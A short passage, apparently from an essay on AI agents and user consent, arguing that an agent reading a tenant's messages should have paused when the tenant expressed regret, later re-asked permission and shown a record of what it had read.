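In the tenant's case, the agent should have stopped reading their messages when they expressed regret, then asked for permission again a week or two later and shown them a record of what it had read. If the tenant then turned the permission back on, that choice would be better evidence of what they want than their acceptance in June, because they would have made it while the agent wasn't reading their messages. During the pause, the tenant would have to write a few letters themselves.
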